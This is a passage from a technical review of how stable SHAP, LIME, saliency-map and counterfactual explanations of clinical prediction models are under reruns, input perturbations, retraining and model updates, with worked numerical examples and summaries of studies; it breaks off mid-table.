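Suppose a patient's SHAP values are 0.30 for lactate, 0.11 for age, 0.10 for creatinine, 0.09 for heart rate and 0.08 for sodium. A rerun gives 0.30, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 in the same order. Here is how the measures judge that rerun and two other possible changes, ranking inputs by magnitude:

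| Change from the first explanation | Top-3 overlap | Rank correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rerun above | 1 of 3 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Every value doubles | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Lactate changes from +0.30 to −0.30 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The rerun's agreement is poor by rank and excellent by distance because only four nearly tied inputs changed order, and lactate still dominates. The reversed sign would matter much more to a clinician, but neither rank measure detects it. An audit that reports only one measure can therefore flag a trivial change or miss a reversed sign.

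### Redrawing the background patients

The SHAP documentation suggests a background of 100 randomly chosen training cases. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether that is enough, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They trained a neural network on 31,442 admissions to predict death in hospital, then explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each background size, from 100 to 1,000 patients, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recalculated the SHAP values with each one. They used DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks that does not sample subsets, so only the background changed between runs.

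A linear model shows roughly what to expect. If lactate has a standard deviation of 1.5 mmol/L among patients, the mean lactate of 100 random patients has a standard error of 0.15 mmol/L. If lactate's weight in the model is 0.5, its SHAP value has a standard error of 0.075. With 1,000 patients, the SHAP value's standard error falls to 0.024, a tenfold drop in variance. In the intensive care data, the drop in variance ranged from about fivefold for heart rate to about 23-fold for sodium.

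The remaining error can be large for an individual patient. Yuan and colleagues' formula sums the variance over all 13,476 explained admissions, so dividing by that number and taking the square root gives a typical standard deviation for one admission. For age, this is about 0.11 with 100 background patients and 0.03 with 1,000. Because the network outputs a probability, 0.11 means 11 percentage points, and only 8.8% of the admissions ended in death.

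Rankings averaged over all the patients were steadier, but mostly at the top and bottom. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking of 21 variables into quarters and compared every pair of the 100 rankings. They scored whether each quarter kept the same members with the Jaccard index, and whether neighbouring variables kept their order with BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

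| Part of the ranking | Same members, 100 patients | Same members, 1,000 patients | Same order, 100 patients | Same order, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Second quarter | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The formula for the order scores takes a fourth root, which makes the rankings look more stable than they are. A comparison that keeps one neighbouring pair in order scores at least about 0.67, so an average of 0.48 means that more than a quarter of the comparisons kept no neighbouring pair in order. Redrawing 100 background patients often changed the order within the top group here, which is the same kind of change as the swap between lactate and age that puzzled the hospital's data team. Averaging over more patients does not solve this, because any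 error in the background affects them all.

These results come from one network and one hospital, and computing time grows in proportion to the size of the background dataset. A team that reuses one stored background dataset avoids redrawing it, but the SHAP values are still relative to the patients in that dataset.

The composition of the background matters as well as its size. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) also used MIMIC-III and compared backgrounds of equal size in which 8.8% or 50% of the patients had the outcome. Raising that share raises the average prediction that SHAP uses as its starting point. A larger sample would not reconcile the two sets of SHAP values, because they are measured from different starting points.

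### Reruns on newer models and wider records

Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP five times for each case, with a new random background of 100 each time. Two of their datasets are clinical. One has eight measurements from each of 392 women and predicts diabetes, and the other has 278 features from each of 420 patients and concerns cardiac arrhythmia. These are the results for a transformer, a type of neural network:

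| Result of the reruns | Diabetes | Arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose top-ranked input differed in at least one of five runs | 11% | 55% |
| Pairs of runs with a different top three | 30% | about 80% |

In the arrhythmia data, Kernel SHAP was set to keep only ten nonzero values per patient, and two runs typically shared about five of those ten inputs. The gap between the two datasets suggests that stable explanations in a test with eight inputs may not carry over to a model such as the Mayo Clinic's Control Tower, which has 126. It doesn't prove that more inputs cause more instability, because the datasets differ in other ways.

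Almost none of the reruns on the diabetes data and the three financial datasets crossed the study's threshold for disagreement by Euclidean distance. The threshold is lenient because it is the distance expected between two explanations that divide the same total at random around a common pattern. Small changes in nearly tied values can reorder a list without changing the attributions much, as in the first row of the earlier example.

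Results on two of the datasets help separate the effect of sampling the background data from that of sampling the input subsets. When Hwang and colleagues used all the training patients as the background for the diabetes model, its disagreement rates rounded to zero. The model had eight inputs, so Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 256 subsets and nothing random remained. For a credit dataset with 16 inputs, Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets, and the top three inputs for neural networks still changed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons even with the full background.

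A larger background made explanations more stable, but not always stable enough. On a bigger credit dataset, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Explanations of confident predictions weren't reliably more stable either. One loan applicant had a predicted probability of bad credit of 0.94, yet two runs gave her top-three lists with no input in common. Most applicants in that dataset had more stable explanations, and the median applicant had three inputs that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. A hospital could report only the inputs that keep appearing across runs.

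K-means clustering can make SHAP look stable while distorting its explanations. It replaces the background with a small set of cluster centres, and Yuan and colleagues mention it as a way to make a background representative. Hwang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations agreed with each other because they shared the same distortion. On the larger credit dataset, with a decision tree, the top three features from K-means differed from those from the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random backgrounds.

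Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, reported more favourable results for SHAP. They took 50 cases from each of four datasets and explained each case 50 times with SHAP and LIME. For each case, they measured how far down the ranking of inputs they could go before the values of different inputs began to overlap between runs. On diabetes data with a random forest, SHAP's values were almost identical in every run, and LIME's stable ranking was always shorter. The results were closer on heart disease data, where SHAP's stable ranking was at least as long as LIME's for 74% of patients, and LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's for 36%.

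Differences in setup help reconcile the two studies. Hwang and colleagues drew new background data for every run, whereas Conti and colleagues gave SHAP and LIME the same background data and used enough samples for SHAP to stabilize on the simpler datasets. An auditor can achieve this stability by storing the background data and using enough samples. Conti and colleagues also found that the number of runs had little effect on their measure in most cases, so a few reruns may be enough for a first check.

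Computing time is the main obstacle to repeating explanations. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) estimates that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Five repeats with Kernel SHAP would take about two months. The study instead explained roughly 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and a hospital could measure repeatability on a sample of that size. The study also found that Integrated Gradients was much faster than SHAP or LIME and followed the models' behaviour more closely. Integrated Gradients moves from a reference input to the patient's values in fixed steps, so repeating it with the same reference gives the same answer.

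### Small changes to the patient's record

In another kind of test, researchers change the patient's record slightly and generate a new explanation. A lactate of 4.0, for example, could easily have come back from the laboratory as 4.1. Conti and colleagues credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with the first formal measure of this sensitivity for explanations of single predictions. Agarwal and colleagues later proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the model's internal representation or its output.

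In 2026, Qureshi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each encoded input in four healthcare datasets, on caesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. They then recomputed the explanations and summed the absolute changes in the attributions. LIME's explanations varied more from patient to patient than SHAP's and followed the model less closely. They point out that the noise ignores physiological limits and is also added to whole-number codes for categories. A code of 1.01 for sex does not describe a patient, so the test measures numerical sensitivity and can't show whether an explanation would stay stable under ordinary laboratory variation.

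Even with realistic changes, a stable explanation is not always the correct one. Take the lactate model with the interaction, a 70-year-old patient, and a single background patient aged 60 with a lactate of 2:

| Patient's lactate | SHAP value, lactate | SHAP value, age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

A change of 0.2 mmol/L has changed both attributions substantially, and age's attribution has risen although the patient is no older. The explanation should change, because the new measurement crosses the model's threshold of 3 and raises her log-odds by 0.4.

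With exact SHAP and a fixed background, a patient's attributions can change only if the model's output changes, either for her own record or for one of the artificial records that mix her values with the background's. So if a tiny change in the input changes the explanation, the model is responsible, and the developers should ask whether a patient's risk ought to jump at that point. With a sampling method, the auditor first has to explain the unchanged record several times to see how much the attributions vary between runs. Only a change larger than that variation can be attributed to the new lactate value.

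### Disagreement between methods

More samples cannot make two methods agree if they measure different things. Patient C is 85 years old and has a lactate of 2 mmol/L. SHAP assigns 0.0 to her lactate, because it equals the background mean, and 0.5 to her age. LIME estimates how steeply the score responds to each input. If a typical spread is 1.5 mmol/L for lactate and 15 years for age, the slopes scaled by those spreads are 0.75 for lactate and 0.30 for age. SHAP therefore ranks age first and LIME ranks lactate first, although both are correct about the same additive model.

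Disagreement between explanation methods is a smaller problem for an audit over time than instability within one method, which adds noise to every comparison. A team that always uses SHAP can still track changes in SHAP values, even if LIME would have given a different ranking from the start. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone switches methods partway, for example by comparing a LIME ranking from launch with a SHAP ranking a year later.

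Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) systematically measured disagreement between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw values from different methods were not comparable, so they looked for agreement on the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top *k* features from two methods: how many are shared, how many shared features have the same rank, how many have the same sign, and how many match on both. The other two are rank correlation and the proportion of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

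They applied the measures to six explanation methods on two tabular datasets, news articles and photographs, none of them clinical. To rule out sampling noise, they ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. On criminal justice records with seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple cases. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

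For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored whole regions of a photograph, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, both scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. A low correlation between pixel rankings does not necessarily mean that two saliency maps highlight different parts of a scan, because neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without changing the map much.

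Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

More recent comparisons on clinical data range from almost no agreement to complete agreement on the leading features. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when one input is shuffled among patients. It therefore depends on the true outcomes as well as the model, so there is little reason to expect it to match the other two. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME both placed the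 heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age in the top three.

*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* falls between these results. SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average was 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression, a simpler model, which suggests that model complexity doesn't explain all the disagreement.

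*Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of electrical signals from eye movements, reports rank correlations between SHAP and LIME from 0.24 for a single decision tree to 0.83 for a random forest. However, it compared SHAP rankings for the whole model with LIME explanations of selected, correctly classified samples. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing individual cases with an average, and would appear even if both rankings came from SHAP.

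The heart failure study overstates its result when it treats the matching top three as proof that these are the core predictors whatever the method. SHAP and LIME both feed altered records to the model, so an odd response to implausible combinations of values could distort both explanations in the same way.

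## Explanations after retraining on similar data

Storing the background data and using enough samples makes SHAP repeatable only while the model stays the same. When a hospital retrains the model, SHAP explains a new function, which may use the inputs differently even if its accuracy and the patients are unchanged. An auditor who compares explanations before and after an update therefore needs to know how much retraining on similar data alone would change them.

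### Why similar data can produce different models

Model multiplicity is common with clinical data because many measurements carry overlapping information. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure (the pressures while the heart contracts and while it relaxes) rise and fall together in most people, so a model can often predict heart disease about equally well by relying on either.

Suppose two versions of a linear model both give the pressures a combined weight of 0.6, measured in log-odds per standard deviation. The earlier version puts 0.5 on systolic pressure and 0.1 on diastolic, and the retrained version does the reverse. With the background means at the population averages, two patients get these SHAP values, systolic first:

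| Patient | Earlier version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Both pressures 1 standard deviation above average | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Systolic 1 above average, diastolic 1 below | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |

The two versions give the first patient the same score, although their explanations attribute it to different measurements. Their scores for the second patient differ by 0.8, which multiplies her odds by 2.2. If the two pressures have a correlation of 0.8, patients like her are rare, and the scores typically differ by only about 0.25. The two versions could easily have the same overall accuracy.

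Training data determine the combined weight much more precisely than the split. For a linear regression on *n* patients, with two standardised inputs correlated at ρ and a residual variance of σ², the variances of the estimates are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1+\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+\rho)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is nine times that of the sum. Both variances shrink as the number of patients grows, so explanations should change less after retraining when the dataset is larger.

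Flexible models have further sources of variation. When two inputs are nearly tied for the best split, a decision tree has to split on one of them, and every later split depends on that choice. A neural network starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same records can learn to use them differently.

Hwang and colleagues also retrained their models with five random seeds, keeping SHAP's settings fixed, and compared this with redrawing the background data. Retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations on the two smaller datasets, the diabetes data and a set of 988 credit applicants, while redrawing the background data caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 people. A hospital can avoid the disagreement caused by redrawing if it stores its background data, which leaves retraining as the main concern even for a large dataset.

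### Bootstrapping three clinical datasets

Matijevic and Yau (2026) provide the most direct clinical evidence in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They varied the training sample by bootstrapping, which imitates collecting a fresh sample from the same population. Bootstrapping draws patients from the original dataset at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, so some patients appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all.

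They trained 200 neural networks on bootstrap samples of each dataset, all with the same inputs and the same two hidden layers. They don't say whether the networks also started from different random weights, so some of the variation in the results may come from that. For GUSTO-I, a heart attack trial from the early 1990s, the networks predicted death within 30 days. For Framingham, a long-running heart study, they predicted coronary heart disease. SUPPORT followed seriously ill hospital patients.

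For each dataset, they also trained one ordinary network on the original sample and compared its predictions with the median prediction of the 200. They counted a prediction as deviating significantly if fewer than 5% of the bootstrapped networks lay as far from the median:

| Dataset | Patients | Average distance from the median, in percentage points | Predictions that deviated significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
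| GUSTO-I | 40,830 | 5.9 | 87% |
| Framingham | 4,434 | 8.8 | 55% |
| SUPPORT | 9,103 | 9.2 | 58% |

Only 7% of the GUSTO-I patients died, so the average distance there was almost as large as the average risk. If the ordinary network behaved like one more bootstrapped network, about 5% of its predictions should deviate significantly on average, as 6% did in simulated data. The 87% in the last column could mean that this network was an unlucky fit or that its training differed systematically from that of the others, but one ordinary network per dataset isn't enough to tell which.

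Matijevic and Yau then computed SHAP values for twenty of the bootstrapped networks. The Framingham networks had six inputs: sex, age, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. In one network, diastolic and systolic pressure were the two most important inputs, but in others they ranked lower, and in some they came last. Matijevic and Yau report this spread only in plots, without a summary statistic such as the standard deviation of the ranks. The plots still show that rankings can be this unstable with thousands of patients and a short list of familiar measurements.

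A simple swap between the pressures would move one up the ranking and the other down, so it doesn't explain how both reached the top together. The network may have given them opposite signs. For example, weights of 0.9 and −0.3 still sum to 0.6, but both pressures look important in a ranking that ignores the signs. Alternatively, networks may differ in how much of the risk they attribute to age, which is correlated with blood pressure. The signs would help to distinguish these explanations, but Matijevic and Yau do not report them.

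If the hospital whose top input changed from lactate to age retrained its model during the year, retraining alone could also explain the new ranking. The data team could check by refitting the original model on bootstrap samples of the original data and counting how often age comes first.

### Ranking inputs across many refits

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, based a new importance score on repeated refitting. They first took a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 measurements of gene activity, and split it at random into training and test data three times. The classifier from each split made no errors on its test patients, but the three leading genes differed substantially between splits. A laboratory that followed up the leading genes from one split would be choosing its experiments partly by chance.

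The method draws a bootstrap sample, refits the model, computes SHAP values for the patients left out of the sample, and adds up their magnitudes for each input. After many repetitions, input *j* has a proportion *P*<sub>0j</sub> of refits in which its total was zero, a median *m*<sub>j</sub> of its nonzero totals, and a standard deviation *s*<sub>j</sub> of all its totals, zeros included. The score is

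$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

An input with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24. If the first input had received zero in 40% of refits, with its other totals still around 10, the zeros would also raise its standard deviation to about 5.1, and its score would drop to about 12. The score captures only the randomness from the choice of training records. Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the model itself to future work, so the score could miss much of the variation between neural networks.

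They tested the score on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 inputs, ten of which carried real information. The score ranked eight of those ten in the top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or 10. A SHAP ranking from a single model placed five in the top 12 according to the results table, although the text says four, and it assigned no importance to the strongest input. LIME placed six in the top 12, including the strongest. The comparison does not include a plain average of SHAP values over the same refits, so the improvement may come mostly from repeated refitting rather than from the score's formula.

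Results on real data were less decisive. On the leukaemia data, models trained on the genes that RoSHAP selected were highly accurate. On a dataset of 6,598 molecular shapes, RoSHAP and the other selection methods performed about equally, probably because many inputs were similarly informative.

Refitting a model 1,000 times takes a lot of computing time. Xiang and colleagues prove that an input's total across patients is approximately normally distributed under certain conditions, which would justify using far fewer refits. Ten refits would take about a hundredth of the time. However, the proof assumes that the contributions from different patients are independent. Contributions calculated from the same refitted model can vary together, because if that model doesn't use an input, the input's contribution is zero for every patient. The approximation also failed on the leukaemia data, where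 a few patients accounted for most of the variance. Refits vary most on small datasets, so the approximation may be least reliable on the datasets for which hospitals most need it.

RoSHAP suits a researcher choosing genes to study, but it can mislead an auditor. Suppose systolic blood pressure dominates half of the refitted models and matters little in the rest. Its RoSHAP score will be low because its importance varies so much, even if the hospital's own model relies on it more than on any other feature.

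### Updates that flip predictions

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated a sequence of updates on dated records, rather than imitating an update by bootstrapping. They used four public datasets on type 1 diabetes, with about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 people under 20. The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. They divided each dataset into six batches by date and compared four strategies: retraining on all past batches, retraining on a random subset of the past data, retraining on the latest batch alone, and leaving the model unchanged.

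Retraining on all past data or on a random subset gave an average AUROC of 0.64–0.65, compared with 0.59–0.62 for retraining on only the latest batch or leaving the model unchanged. Using all past data also gave the most consistent predictions across models refitted on bootstrap samples. Retraining on the latest batch gave no more consistent predictions than leaving the model unchanged, and it widened the differences in error rates between patient groups.

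Between consecutive updates, 0–7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk. About 4.2% of the older patients had unstable predictions by this measure, compared with 1.3% of the younger ones. Bilionis and colleagues compared models with nearly the best available performance at each stage and found that pairs of them disagreed on roughly 20–32% of predictions. Consecutive versions trained on all past data share most of their records, which probably keeps them similar. The disagreement among near-equal models suggests that the developer's original choice of model was more arbitrary than any single update.

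Bilionis and colleagues did not compute explanations, but when retraining flips a patient's prediction, her full SHAP explanation must also change. Her SHAP values add up to her score minus the average score, so a change in her score must change at least one SHAP value or the average. The change in the explanation may be tiny, since a score that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 can cross the threshold.

An explanation can change even when the prediction does not. In the blood pressure example, the patient with two high readings kept exactly the same score while the SHAP values for her pressures swapped. A flip rate of 7% therefore doesn't limit how many explanations could have changed, and a hospital that monitors only flips could miss a complete change in how the model uses its inputs. The exact rates may not apply to stronger models, because models with an AUROC of 0.65 can disagree a lot while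 performing almost equally well.

### Saliency maps from separately trained networks

Arun and colleagues (2021) tested how retraining affects saliency maps for chest X-rays. They used "repeatability" for agreement between two networks of the same design that started from different random weights, and "reproducibility" for agreement between networks of different designs. Repeatability as defined for an explanation audit instead concerns a single trained model. The maps varied considerably between the two networks of the same design, and agreement between different designs was even lower for every method they considered.

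Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, repeated this kind of test with 20 networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. They trained four network designs on each of five overlapping selections of training images, drawn from a set of 739 photographs of the back of the eye. Any two selections shared three-quarters of their images.

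Sigut and colleagues compared regions instead of single pixels. They divided each photograph into the background and six sectors of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. For every map, they kept the pixels with at least 75% of the maximum value and calculated the share in each region. They then computed the rank correlation between two networks' shares over all 148 test images.

They also needed to know what a meaningless correlation looks like. Maps from a trained network and from an untrained one with random weights had correlations of up to about 0.25 in magnitude. Two of the nine saliency methods failed another check because their maps changed too little after training with half the labels randomised, so Sigut and colleagues dropped both. The remaining seven gave these results:

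| Networks compared | Rank correlation between their maps |
|---|---|
| Same design (VGG19 or InceptionV3), different training selections | Medians generally 0–0.25, maximum near 0.5 |
| Same design (ResNet50 or Xception), different training selections | Higher medians, some values above 0.5 |
| Different designs, same training selection | Averages around 0.125 |

For many pairs of trained networks, the maps agreed no better than the extreme cases in the comparison with untrained networks. Grouping pixels into anatomical regions did not resolve the disagreement, so at least part of it was about which area of the eye mattered.

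Sigut and colleagues warn against blaming the saliency methods for all of this. If several parts of the photograph each contain enough information to detect glaucoma, different networks may learn to use different parts, and accurate maps should show that. This is model multiplicity in images, with correlated regions in place of correlated measurements. If the highlighted area moves from one side of the optic disc to the other after an update, the map could be accurately reflecting a harmless change in the model.

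Work on larger datasets has been more encouraging. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* trained networks to classify brain scans by age and sex 20 times, using different random samples and a training size of 10,000. It concluded that the relevance estimates for brain regions were robust, using both a gradient method and one that hides a brain network and measures the effect on the output. The training set was about 17 times as large as the set of glaucoma images, and the results concerned brain regions, not individual pixels, so it is still unclear how stable a single patient's map would be.

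Xiang and colleagues show this instability in everyday photographs. They refitted a vision transformer (a neural network that processes an image in patches) 50 times and examined a picture of a ship that most versions classified correctly. The highest SHAP value fell on the water in one version and on the ship in another. The map combining the versions mainly highlighted the ship, which would have reassured a user of the version that relied on the water.

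A 2026 review, *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, notes that most studies in its field neither report whether they fixed the random seeds nor show how performance varied over repeated runs. Without even this information, readers have little basis for judging whether the saliency maps would stay similar if the model were retrained.

### Models that keep learning

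In continual learning, developers update a network on each new batch of data instead of retraining it from scratch. Networks trained this way tend to forget what they learned from earlier batches. In *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024) asked whether their explanations degrade too. They compared each continually trained model with an offline model of the same design trained on all the data at once. They use "explanation drift" to mean the distance between the two models' explanations, which is narrower than a change in a whole population's explanations over time.

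Cossu and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy produced different explanations in all their experiments. Models updated only on the newest data often produced explanations far from those of the offline model, which was trained on all the data at once. Replay, which stores some earlier examples and mixes them into later training, kept the explanations much closer. The pattern was the same with SHAP and with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input.

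Replay worked less well for fully trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and are a natural choice for hospital time series. Their explanations stayed poorly aligned with the offline model's. When the recurrent part of the network kept its random initial weights, explanations drifted much less and accuracy was comparable.

These experiments added new classes with every update, as if an X-ray model had to learn a new disease each time. Updating a sepsis model with another quarter's patients would probably cause less forgetting. The same data could also have produced many other offline models, so a fair test would include the distance between two offline models. Replay requires the developer to keep patient records, which privacy rules may restrict.

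Another approach is to train the network to preserve its earlier explanations. Ebrahimi and colleagues stored saliency maps with the replay examples and penalised the network when its new maps differed from them. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) point out in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* that if the network already relied on an irrelevant part of the image when it produced the stored map, the penalty teaches later versions to keep relying on it. For example, the penalty could preserve an X-ray model's dependence on a marker in the corner of the film.

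Elisha and colleagues instead choose the targets independently of the network. A language model lists visual features that define each class, such as a bird's curved beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the image. Training rewards the network for relying on those regions. Elisha and colleagues report better accuracy and less forgetting than earlier methods on non-medical images. In medicine, the approach would depend on a correct list of the relevant signs, and it could make a network less likely to use a valid sign missing from the list.

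Training on explanations also creates a problem for auditors. If a developer has penalised every change in the saliency maps, stable maps show that the penalty worked and are no longer independent evidence that the model is sound. Tools that measure stability can't solve this. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* proposes an index that detects sudden changes in a sequence of explanations and tests it on simulated time series, but a network trained to repeat an old mistake would score well on it.

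### What the remedies cost

An average of SHAP values over many refitted models need not describe the one model a hospital uses, but the hospital can close this gap by making its predictions with the average of the models. For *M* models explained with the same background data, the linearity of SHAP gives

$$\phi_j\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m\right)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_j(f_m)$$

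The average attribution is then the exact SHAP value of the deployed ensemble. Matijevic and Yau argue that ensembles are less interpretable because their members use the inputs differently. That matters less when no member makes a prediction on its own, although a clinician can no longer trace the prediction through a single network. The main drawback is computing time, since their ensemble has to run 200 networks for every prediction and every altered record that SHAP creates. An ensemble also doesn't eliminate sampling error, because all its members learn from the same original patients. A new ensemble trained on next year's patients could still have different explanations.

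Grouping correlated inputs takes much less work. When two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their estimated total weight is a third of that of the difference between their weights, so the total should vary less after retraining. An analyst has to add the signed SHAP values for each patient before taking magnitudes. Otherwise, for a patient with both pressures one standard deviation above average, weights of 0.9 and −0.3 would give a total of 1.2 instead of 0.6. The group total describes the deployed model accurately but, as with the two lactate results, doesn't show whether the model has switched from relying on one input to the other.

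Matijevic and Yau propose penalising unstable predictions during training. They first train the 200 bootstrapped networks, then train a final one with an extra penalty for differing from the others in its log predictions. This reduced the average distance from the bootstrap median from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points in GUSTO-I, but only from 8.8 to 5.7 in Framingham and from 9.2 to 7.1 in SUPPORT. AUROC stayed about the same. Training takes slightly more computation than for the ensemble, but only one network runs afterwards, so SHAP explains the model in use directly.

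It is less clear that the penalty stabilises explanations. In the results section, the rank correlation between the SHAP values of the penalised and ordinary networks was 0.86 in GUSTO-I, 0.92 in Framingham and 0.53 in SUPPORT, although the abstract gives 0.89 and 0.97 for the first two. These correlations measure how much the penalty altered the explanations, but an auditor needs to know whether the explanations of two penalised networks trained on different samples would agree. The penalty applies only to predictions, and the two blood pressure models at the start of this section made similar predictions for most patients while using the inputs very differently.

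Inherently interpretable models, such as a logistic regression with a few inputs, avoid the errors of a separate explanation method because anyone can read their weights. They are not necessarily less accurate. Bilionis and colleagues chose logistic regression because it was the most stable and best performing of the four model types they tried, but its predictions still flipped after updates. The variance formulas for correlated inputs apply to linear regression, so readable weights can be just as arbitrary as SHAP values.

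A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, can make the weights steadier. In the linear regression with a correlation of 0.8, a penalty strong enough to halve the standard deviation of the estimated difference between the two weights shrinks their total by only 10%. But it also halves the difference, on average, so if systolic pressure matters more than diastolic, the model will understate how much more. For images, a simple regression on pixels is seldom a realistic substitute for a neural network.

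Whichever remedy a team chooses, it still has to decide whether the change after an update is unusual. Refitting the old model on bootstrap samples gives a range for each SHAP average, but that range can be too narrow. If the new version is trained on an equally large set of entirely new patients, both versions contain sampling error, so the difference between their SHAP averages has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of the bootstrap refits. With normally distributed estimates, a 95% bootstrap range around the old value would then produce a false alarm about 17% of the time. Widening the range by a factor of 1.4 would bring the rate back to 5%.

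## Counterfactual explanations after model updates

Retraining can also invalidate a counterfactual explanation, because it can move the line between alarm and no alarm.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, write the usual search as an optimisation problem:

$$x'=\underset{z\in\mathcal A}{\arg\min}\; c(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(z)=1$$

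Here *x* is the patient's record, *z* is an altered version of it, and *c*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between them or the effort of getting from *x* to *z*. *M*(*z*) = 1 means the model gives the desired output. The set 𝒜 contains the changes the search may make, and it can exclude changes to age and ethnicity. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* adds that counterfactuals for patients must be physiologically plausible and preserve legitimate correlations between inputs. For example, a search should not lower a patient's systolic blood pressure below her diastolic pressure.

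In the hypothetical lactate model, patient A has a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L, and her alarm clears if it is below 3.0. If the laboratory reports one decimal place, her nearest counterfactual is a lactate of 2.9. Now suppose the hospital retrains the model and everyone's log-odds rise by 0.1. At 0.5 per mmol/L, that moves her threshold from 3.0 to 2.8:

| Counterfactual lactate | Distance from 4.0 | Original model | Retrained model |
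|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1.1 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | No alarm | No alarm |

The nearest counterfactual fails because the search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold. If retraining moves the threshold at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mmol/L, the counterfactual at 2.9 mmol/L fails about 31% of the time and the one at 2.5 fails less than 1% of the time. If the measurement were continuous, the nearest counterfactual would lie almost exactly on the threshold and fail about half the time.

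### Early experiments on loans, bail and schools

Most research on this problem concerns people who want to reverse a decision, such as a refused loan, and calls the advice they receive algorithmic recourse. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model on one dataset and generated counterfactuals for everyone with an unfavourable prediction. They then trained a second model of the same type on a shifted dataset and counted how many of the counterfactuals it classified as unfavourable.

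They used bail records from 1978 and 1980, student records from Jordan and Kuwait, and a German credit dataset before and after corrections. On the bail records, they compared a gradient search by Wachter and colleagues with an integer-programming method by Ustun and colleagues that uses only values already present in the data:

| Model | Accuracy, 1978 and 1980 | Failed, gradient search | Failed, integer programming |
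|---|---|---|---|
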